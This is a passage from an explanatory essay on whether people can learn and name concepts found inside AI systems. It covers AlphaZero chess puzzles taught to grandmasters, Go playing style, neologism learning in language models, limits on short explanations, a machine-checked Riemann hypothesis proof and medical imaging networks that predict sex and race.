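| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but only because of that weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

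Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed the quiet queen move that followed. In a later puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board to break up Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations showed that this would leave the rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster had not learned the concept. They suggest that people give more weight to factors such as king safety, and that learning the concept may take more examples.

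The teaching used no names or definitions. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Their rough label for one is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would hardly help anyone find a move. The players learned despite the lack of good labels, but the researchers expect that other fields may need new language.

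### How much the grandmaster test proves

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The first player accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles, and the fourth for only one. If nobody had learned anything and both sets of puzzles were equally hard, all four players would still improve by chance up to one time in 16. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier.

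The more serious problem is the lack of a control group. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's answers may guess that the next one will also be a surprising move, and could score better without having learned any particular concept. The researchers controlled for this in the student network by training it on unrelated positions for comparison, but they didn't do the same with people.

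Answers were also scored only on whether the player chose AlphaZero's move. Grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then played something else, which counted as a failure even if they had understood the idea. AlphaZero's move may also not be the best one for a person. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself and was not trained to win quickly, whereas a tired human with limited time may sensibly prefer a simpler position.

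It is also debatable whether the players learned new concepts or new uses for old ones. The grandmaster who missed the bishop manoeuvre later called it "clever" because it provoked the pawn, which is an ordinary chess explanation. Schut and colleagues say that provoking pawn weaknesses with a bishop is not a new idea, but they count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They suspect AlphaZero differs from people mostly in which concepts it applies to which positions. The study is therefore good evidence that strong players can learn from a network's internal patterns, but weaker evidence that those patterns are foreign to human thought.

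Researchers do not seem to have repeated the test with other players. A follow-up, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), points out that the AlphaZero study covered only standard chess. It examines another network that plays standard chess at a rating of 2750 but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. That network's skill evidently relies heavily on familiar positions. If the same is true of AlphaZero, some of its concepts may be less general than they look.

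### What happened in professional Go

Go provides evidence from many more players, because professionals have trained with superhuman programs for about ten years. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled the fights on a board are. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network, and linked points by how much a random extra stone would change the control of both at once, as estimated by a Go program. Their measure of tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, a number that grows when many points are strongly linked. When it is high, one move can affect several fights.

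Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Since 2016 it has been close to that of the Go program Leela Zero. Compared with earlier professionals, recent ones play slightly closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often, while a mixed group of tournament programs does the opposite. Players therefore don't seem to have reached this level of tension by copying where programs put their stones.

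The title credits AI with teaching people this style, but the data can't establish that. The increase began years before AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and the study has no comparison group of players who trained without AI. The data also don't show whether players understand why the programs' moves work. Cerioli and colleagues cite research that links exposure to AI with better and more novel moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. Players could converge in this way partly by memorising. The evidence from Go therefore supports the claim that people can pick up something from superhuman play, but it doesn't identify the concepts they picked up.

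### The case for new words

A grandmaster can learn a concept privately from examples, but people need a way to refer to it if they want to discuss it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts, as chess players did when they named forks and pins. A successful word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and "thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of AI should similarly fall between a complete map of the network and a record of its behaviour.

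New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". And they can discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. For example, Hewitt and colleagues would rename the sentiment neuron's concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine.

People can learn only so many words. A sparse autoencoder can list thousands of features for a single model, and a dictionary that long would be useless to an engineer. Hewitt and colleagues note that most new words in human languages die out and only the useful ones survive. That is a reasonable answer, but it means somebody has to decide which few machine concepts are worth naming.

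### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for each new word and trained only that embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word described, and an answer of that kind, such as one only a sentence long.

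They measured success by how far the model moved from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (new behaviour − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

Across seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, the new words scored 92% on average. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. To test each definition, they substituted it for the new word in the original request and checked whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. This resembles the rabbit experiment with natural language autoencoders.

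When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scored (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not expect it to mean brevity.

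Longer descriptions worked better than synonyms. The researchers asked the model 12 questions about each new word and had Gemini summarise the replies as an instruction. These instructions scored 83% on average, compared with 39% for the best synonym of each word. But for a word that made the model use "like" very often, the instruction scored only 32%, while the word itself scored 103%.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate. The instruction for wrong answers was to give random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127% because following it produces bad answers, but a quite different instruction could get the same score. The synonyms may also partly reflect how training began. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "identical" and "accurate" itself.

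### A name is only a start

Most of these new words stood for things that people already understand, such as flattery. The exception was a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger model, Gemini. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% of the time when given a few examples instead. The researchers could therefore use the word to get these answers without being able to say what the answers have in common.

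Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Suppose the engineer in the cooling plant finds a direction in the controller's activations that tracks the pattern across forty sensors, and calls it "drell". She can then report that the controller switched off the chiller because drell was high. If changing that direction changes the decision, her report may be faithful. But it isn't yet an explanation, because she can't tell from tomorrow's readings whether drell will be high.

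To learn that, she would need examples and practice, like the grandmasters, and she may need far more of both. According to *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025), a concept takes little description to communicate when both sides already have similar experience. An English speaker can explain "horse" to a Chinese speaker with one line in a dictionary, but people who have never seen a horse need a long description of its anatomy and behaviour. Hu measures how much description is needed with conditional complexity, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If x is the concept and y is the learner's experience, a grandmaster's y includes thousands of chess positions, but no operator's y includes watching forty sensors at once.

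Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point using the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond their present ability. A concept useful to a machine may be far beyond it, so findings from four world champions may not generalise to ordinary operators.

### Building a shared vocabulary

Teaching might work better if both sides could ask questions. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems keep their own internal representations but also maintain a list of concepts that people understand, which they would use to explain their decisions and take advice. People would supply the initial concepts, with examples of each, and the list would grow as gaps appeared. The researchers call this vocabulary reconciliation.

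Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe how a system can discover such a gap. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character must jump over a skull to reach a key. A user asks why the character didn't simply walk left. The system tries that move in a simulator and finds that it fails. It then looks for the missing condition in three steps:

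1. It lists every known concept that is absent from the situation where the move failed. These might include "no skull on the left" and "standing on a ladder".
2. It samples other situations where the same move succeeds. If a concept is absent from one of those too, the move can't depend on it, so the system crosses it off.
3. It repeats this until one concept remains or the list is empty. If only "no skull on the left" remains, that is the explanation.

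An empty list is evidence that the vocabulary lacks the relevant concept. The system can then show the user one situation where the move works and one where it fails, and prompt the user to identify the difference. The engineer could use the same procedure with a simulator of the cooling plant. She might ask why the controller didn't leave the chiller on, and learn at least that none of her concepts explains the difference.

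Asking the user for a missing concept helps only if the user knows it and forgot to mention it. If the user doesn't have the concept, the system would need to teach it and suggest a name for it, and Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no sufficiently general method for this. Kambhampati and colleagues expect superhuman systems to run into this problem and suggest borrowing from tutoring software.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose to fill this gap with the long teaching conversation they call agentic interpretability. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where a player could try their own move and see how AlphaZero would reply, as well as reading its calculations. The grandmaster who thought the rook could hold the extra material could then have tested that judgment by playing on against AlphaZero. Players could also test their understanding of a concept on positions that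 nobody had selected in advance. But nobody has yet shown that such a conversation teaches people a concept they lacked.

### Do good systems learn the same concepts?

This effort may be unnecessary if capable systems tend to learn the concepts that people already have. AlphaZero provides some evidence that they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a person. Many of these concepts became readable in the same period of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. The most likely explanation for the overlap with human concepts is that some concepts are useful to any strong player, human or machine.

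The two AlphaZero studies are compatible. A network can contain most of what grandmasters know and still produce patterns on its own games that don't appear on human games. The earlier study mainly looked for concepts that people had already named, so it could not show how much else the network contained.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what 162 image networks share and where they differ. They recorded how each network responded to 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated which photographs it treated as similar. They then broke each network's similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks.

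People looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and judged whether they had anything in common. They found no common object, idea or appearance in 4% of the dimensions shared most widely across networks, compared with 78% of those most specific to one network. This supports the view that networks converge on concepts that people can recognise. The widely shared dimensions also helped to predict people's judgements of similarity and the activity of cells in monkeys' brains.

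But the unshared dimensions mattered just as much to how a network grouped the photographs. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how much it contributed was about 0.01. So even if every network learns the concept "animal", an explanation limited to such concepts may leave out much of what a given network represents. Some of the remaining dimensions may be familiar patterns that the raters missed, as happened with sparse autoencoder features, so the 78% does not measure concepts that people lack. These networks also learned from photographs taken by people, and the study did not test whether systems become more or less like us once they outperform us.

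The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the stronger claim that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. Mahner and colleagues describe several challenges to it. Common measures of similarity can give higher scores to wider and deeper networks, and two networks can behave alike while representing things very differently. Networks trained on different kinds of data also seem to develop similar representations only when the data contain enough of the same information. The last challenge matters for the cooling plant because the engineer and the controller don't receive the same information.

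Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will close the gap. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, for reasons people still can't follow. This shows a difference between people and current systems, but it may reflect a defect in the models rather than a concept worth learning.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who helped found Anthropic, was more hopeful in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He had found the same features in many image networks, and some resembled cells in human brains. One unit responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon". He suggested that networks may become easier to understand as they improve, because their abstractions become crisper, but that beyond some level above human ability they might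 become too alien to understand. He said that where this threshold lies is an empirical question, and thought that understanding systems somewhat stronger than people would already be a great gain for safety.

On this view, convergence below or near human level is only weak evidence about what happens far above it. Olah also quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. The designer Bret Victor replied that people built instruments to make such sounds visible. The comparison is encouraging, but an instrument only changes the form of the information. Even with a screen that showed all forty sensors at once, the engineer would still have to learn to see the pattern.

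### Could a concept be impossible to translate?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against a very strong form of Hamming's worry, the idea that other beings might have a way of thinking that is largely true but can't be translated into our language at all. Davidson assumed that beings with different conceptual schemes would have languages that can't be translated into each other. He then asked what could show that noises were a language if nobody could translate any of them. To treat the noises as speech, we must already be attributing beliefs and meanings to the speakers, and so have begun to interpret them.

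Davidson also thought that our understanding of truth depends on translation. We know what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to be true because we can say that it is true if and only if snow is white. If no sentence of a language had a translation, we could not make sense of the claim that most of its sentences were true.

This argument allows for partial failure. A language may have a word with no equivalent in ours, and we can recognise the gap because we understand most of what its speakers say about the same objects. AlphaZero's concepts seem to be like this. It plays with the same board, pieces and rules as grandmasters, who could discuss nearly every move in ordinary chess terms.

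Davidson added that when translation fails only in part, there may be no clear difference between having different concepts and having different beliefs. The grandmaster who rejected the pawn advance may have lacked AlphaZero's concept of space, or may have had it and misjudged one rook. Four puzzles are too few to tell which, and on Davidson's view even a much longer record might not be enough. This casts some doubt on efforts to sort concepts neatly into human and machine ones, but much less on efforts to teach people to find better moves.

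Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand Maxwell's equations, yet the equations would still be true. If so, there might also be truths that no human could understand. Davidson was also writing about speakers, whereas the cooling controller makes no assertions, and its activations affect the chiller whether or not they count as a language.

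Unlike someone facing an unknown language, the engineer knows what every sensor measures and can calculate every step from the readings to the decision, so she could always describe the unnamed pattern reading by reading. Davidson's argument doesn't establish how long that description would be or whether she could keep it in mind.

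## Are some decisions too complex for any short explanation?

The engineer in the cooling plant could list every reading that affected a decision and what each one did, but the list might be too long for her to follow. A counting argument shows that almost every possible rule for making decisions has this problem. It is much less clear whether the rules that trained networks follow have it too.

### More rules than short texts

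Suppose a simplified controller receives 20 yes-or-no readings, such as whether it is warmer than 25 degrees outside, and decides whether to run a chiller. The readings can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A rule gives a yes or a no for each combination, so there are

2^1,048,576

possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

Short texts are far scarcer. Choosing a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 amounts to about 15.6 yes-or-no choices, so there are about 2^1,561 texts of 100 words, most of them gibberish. A text can describe at most one rule exactly. The share of rules with an exact 100-word description is therefore at most

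2^1,561 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,047,015,

which is zero for every practical purpose. A typical rule needs about 67,000 words, the length of a novel.

An explanation that is only roughly right can be shorter, because one text can then serve for many similar rules. Information theory gives the exchange rate. If a text may be wrong about a share ε of the combinations, almost every rule still needs at least

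1,048,576 × (1 − H(ε)) / 15.6 words,

where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). H is 0 when the text makes no mistakes and 1 when it is wrong half the time.

| Share of decisions the text predicts correctly | Words needed for a typical rule |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67,200 |
| 99% | 61,700 |
| 90% | 35,700 |
| 75% | 12,700 |
| 60% | 2,000 |
| 52.3% | 100 |

Accepting errors in 10% of cases saves almost half the words, but a text of 100 words is hardly better than tossing a coin.

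### Trained networks are not random rules

This calculation gives every possible rule equal weight, and a typical rule assigns answers at random, so changing one reading gives an unrelated answer. A network could not learn such a rule from examples, because they would contain no information about the other combinations of readings. A controller that performs well on evenings it was not trained on must rely on regularities, which allow shorter descriptions.

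A short description can be useless as an explanation, and AlphaZero is an extreme case. Because it learned without any human games, its training program and random seed determine every weight in the finished network, apart from small differences between computers. If x is the finished network, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore small for the network's size. But nobody could use the training program to predict AlphaZero's next move without repeating the training.

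Algorithmic information theory shows that almost all long strings lack short descriptions, but that nobody can prove this of a particular string once the description length in question passes a certain limit. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language alters K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, by no more than a fixed amount. No procedure can calculate K(x) for every string, and Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent system of axioms has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that K(x) exceeds L for any particular x.

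Chaitin's theorem assumes that programs can run without a time limit, but a person must be able to apply an explanation in reasonable time. With a time limit, one could in principle prove that no 100-word text explains a network by testing all 2^1,561 of them, though no computer could finish.

New words complicate the count because people can coin them to fit patterns they have already found. The controller's decision, for example, was the sum of three thousand small effects. If 2,500 of them rise and fall together as the building loses stored heat, one word for that state can replace 2,500 entries in the list, but no word will help if the effects all vary independently. A larger vocabulary by itself barely changes the count, since even a million words would raise the number of 100-word texts only to about 2^1,993.

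### One decision and the whole policy

A system's policy is the rule that gives its decision in every situation. Explaining one decision may require only a small part of that rule. Suppose the simplified controller always runs the chiller when it is warmer than 25 degrees outside, and otherwise follows a table of coin tosses. The whole policy takes more than 33,000 words to write down, but on any evening warmer than 25 degrees, the outdoor temperature is enough to explain the decision.

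Computer scientists call a set of readings a sufficient reason if keeping those readings fixed guarantees the same decision, whatever the others are. The outdoor temperature alone is a sufficient reason on a warm evening, but on a cool evening the smallest sufficient reason usually contains 16 or 17 of the 20 readings.

A short policy can also produce decisions that have no short sufficient reason. Under the policy "Run the chiller if an odd number of the 20 readings are yes," changing any one reading reverses the decision, so every sufficient reason has to list all 20. In that case the policy itself is the best explanation.

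Short reasons can also be hard to find. Parts of a neural network can act as "and", "or" and "not", so a network can compute any logical formula. Checking whether its decision is the same for all possible readings then means checking whether a formula always has the same truth value. No method can do this quickly for every formula unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is at least as hard, because the smallest set of readings is empty exactly when the decision never changes. With 300 sensors, there are about 19.6 billion possible sets of five.

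These results concern the worst possible networks. They also require the reason to hold for every combination of readings, including ones that never occur, such as ice on the roof in a heatwave. The engineer could instead accept a reason that holds in most realistic cases. She could fix five promising readings, draw a thousand realistic sets of values for the rest, and count how often the decision stays the same. If it stays the same 990 times, she has a useful short reason, even if she can't rule out one that uses only four readings.

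### Yampolskiy's two claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of advanced AI will never have a satisfactory explanation. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, but Yampolskiy supports them with different arguments. Both concern superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains, and he accepts that people can understand simple systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

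His case for unexplainability resembles the counting argument. He treats the model and data behind a decision as one long number. A useful explanation has to be shorter than that number while keeping everything relevant to the decision, and no method can shorten every number without losing information. This is true, but it shows only that some numbers can't be shortened without loss, not that the numbers describing trained networks are among them. Much of the model may also be irrelevant to the decision. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who point out that K measures the amount of information in something, not how hard it is to understand.

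He illustrates the claim with a mortgage system that looks at a hundred facts about an applicant. If the system cites only the top one or two, he writes, its explanation is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. Whether the omission matters depends on the applicant. Suppose the system adds up points and approves any total above zero. Income can add or subtract up to 30 points, debt up to 25, and each of the other 98 facts up to half a point. An applicant with the best possible income and debt gets 55 points from those two facts, and the rest can subtract at most 49, so income and debt guarantee approval. An explanation that mentions only those two is complete for the applicant's purposes.

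Another applicant gets 3 points for income, loses 3 for debt, and gains 0.2 from each of the other 98 facts. The total is 19.6, so the system approves this loan too. But the smallest sufficient reason contains income, debt and 71 of the minor facts. Yampolskiy's objection applies well to this decision but badly to the first, although the same system made both.

Yampolskiy bases his argument for incomprehensibility on differences in intelligence. Universities select students by ability because some material is too hard for others, and a superintelligent system's ideas might be too hard for everyone. He predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another, so it is a poor measure of how difficult a concept is. His general point is plausible, but he gives no example of a decision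 beyond human understanding. One of his own examples is a decision people could understand, since a superintelligent chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves.

Neither argument rules out useful partial explanations, because both concern only completely accurate ones. The engineer needs an explanation that lets her predict the system well enough for her purpose. Yampolskiy worries that simplified explanations will mislead, as when parents tell a child that storks bring babies. He also mentions the simplification that a seed and an egg join inside the mother, which, unlike the stork story, would help a child predict some things correctly, such as that a baby needs two parents. Simplified explanations of an AI system can also differ in how well they support prediction, and the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues can help tell them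 apart.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, reaches a milder conclusion from a similar starting point. People can absorb only so much information, so if models keep growing while explanations stay the same length, each explanation has to leave out more. The arithmetic is correct, but a model can double in size without doubling the number of things that affect a given decision. Sarkar also notes that engineers predict how a fluid flows with equations that ignore its particles, so the omitted detail may be too fine-grained to matter.

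People manage with very incomplete explanations of each other's actions. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" has explained being late without deep introspection. As Sarkar points out, this works because the speaker and listener share context and know which alternative the question is about. The engineer can supply some of that context by asking why the controller switched the chiller off *instead of leaving it on for another hour*. The answer can then leave out everything that would have been the same either way.

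### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has a real case of a complete account that is far too long to read. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some easily located ones, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

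A proof is a justification, since it gives a reason to accept the theorem but doesn't reveal how Claude arrived at the argument. This one is still a good test of whether length alone can make a proof too hard to follow, because Lean accepts only terms with exact definitions. Its mathematics also seems largely familiar. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, day and night, would take five and a half years.

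Computers took about a day to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. They look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers.

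### What the shortening shows

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records checks confirming that it proves the same five theorems. The length of the first proof was therefore very weak evidence about the length of the shortest one. Similarly, a long explanation of a decision shows only that nobody has found a shorter one yet.

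Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then said that he was joking and that it was 60,000. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary".

Most of the material could be replaced, even though little of it was unused. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of the original that volunteers had tidied up with a 478,591-line rewrite based on a more readable edition of Sernau's proof. Lean calls individual definitions and results declarations, and deleting those in the tidied version that the main theorems didn't depend on would have removed only 2.8% of the lines taken up by declarations. Only 47 of the rewrite's 26,018 declarations matched one in the tidied version, and nine of those 47 were fixed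 parts of the task.

The average declaration was about 13.5 lines long in both versions, so the rewritten proof was shorter because it had about one thirty-third as many declarations. It also kept its general-purpose results in a separate library that didn't depend on the rest, whereas the main parts of the tidied version all depended on each other. Takamatsu and colleagues don't claim to know why the rewritten proof is shorter, but their comparison suggests that shortening an overlong explanation may require reorganising it, because cutting the unimportant parts could achieve very little.

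A longer version of a proof can be easier to read than a shorter one. Sernau's readable edition has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as his compact one. Its documentation included a warning that only machines had checked the proof and that no mathematician had read it through. About two hundred people had worked on the original archive within days of its release. A decision about one chiller on one warm evening will not attract the effort that a famous theorem does.

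### Accounts for human readers

Several partial explanations of the proof appeared within two weeks. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, summarises it in three sentences and divides it into 14 components. In outline, the argument first puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. It then shows that a zero on one side of the line would make the sums exceed that limit. A symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other side.

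This outline gives a reader some understanding. It shows that the difficulty lies in proving the limit on the sums, since a computer has separately confirmed that the limit implies the hypothesis. It doesn't show why the limit holds, and the longer accounts have gaps at much the same step. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of AI models, grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day. It reduces the key inequality to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves an essential arithmetic bound unproved.

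Mathematicians therefore have a short, incomplete account and a complete one that is too long, much as the trade-off between length and accuracy would suggest. This may be temporary. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres also reports, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

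Mathematicians were already asking what such proofs are worth without understanding before this one appeared. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Terence Tao, one of the signatories. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous solution used to bring new insights, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies' rush to announce solutions leaves no time for this work.

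Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that understanding is the goal but says that mathematicians' idea of understanding keeps changing. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that communities will come to understand AI proofs in the same way, with different people mastering different parts. This is a reasonable hope for mathematics, but shared understanding would help the operators of a cooling plant less, because the person on duty has to decide alone, and quickly, whether to overrule the controller.

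The difficulty of finding an answer is a poor guide to the length of its justification. For example, one counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture that all objects of some kind share a property. Finding it may take years, even if checking it takes only a few lines.

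## What happens when a medical model sees what doctors cannot?

Doctors had never noticed some cues in medical images, yet people learned to use them in fifteen minutes once somebody pointed them out. Other cues remain unidentified, although a network's accuracy shows that they exist. Researchers can study both kinds because they can check a proposed cue against hospital records of many patients' sex or survival.

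### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists look for disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. These photographs show blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but ophthalmologists could not tell from them whether a patient was a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on photographs from 12,026 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

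The networks were clearly superhuman at identifying sex, with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a network gives a higher "male" score to a random man's photograph than to a random woman's, so guessing gives 0.5.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the cue using heatmaps, which shade the parts of a picture that count most towards a prediction. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 heatmaps for each of several predictions without knowing what the predictions were. They agreed that 78% of the heatmaps for sex highlighted the optic disc and 71% highlighted vessels. This hardly narrowed the search, since the disc and vessels are most of what is visible in a healthy retina. A heatmap also can't show whether a network responds to the colour, size or shape of the shaded part. These heatmaps came from smaller, less accurate networks that the researchers had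 trained separately, so they may not describe the networks that scored 0.97.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in June 2020, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later work confirmed that the retina differs by sex, but the networks were less accurate. One network, described in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, was trained on UK Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source, so some of what it had learned probably applied only to the original collection. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs from a mixed group of eye patients, and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans.

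Another team used features that ophthalmologists already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of these features had identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of about 0.78. Women's retinas had stronger green and blue tones and a more oval optic disc, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. A doctor could use these ordinary descriptions of eyes, but the descriptions don't establish what the networks were responding to.

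### Race in an X-ray

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The researchers treat race as a social category, and radiologists know of no reliable sign of it in such images. The three main collections held more than 820,000 chest X-rays from almost 244,000 patients. Networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 when trained and tested on the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a different one.

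The researchers then looked for the cue by removing candidates from the images, or by giving a model only a candidate and no image. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients in two of the collections.

| What the model received | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| The whole X-ray | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The X-ray with its brightest parts dimmed, to hide bone density | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| The patient's diagnoses only | 0.61 | 0.57 |
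| The patient's body mass index only | not tested | 0.55 |

Body build and disease can explain little of the result. The networks also did about equally well in every age group, which is evidence against the idea that they were detecting the accumulated effects of poorer health care.

The information about race does not seem to come from any single part of the image either. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and found that blacking out any one of them made almost no difference to how well a network could tell white patients from others. A network that received only one of the six upper squares still scored between 0.81 and 0.88. The cue is therefore unlikely to be a marker in the corner of the film. When the researchers instead filtered out the large shapes and kept the fine detail, networks still performed well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could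 not recognise as X-rays.

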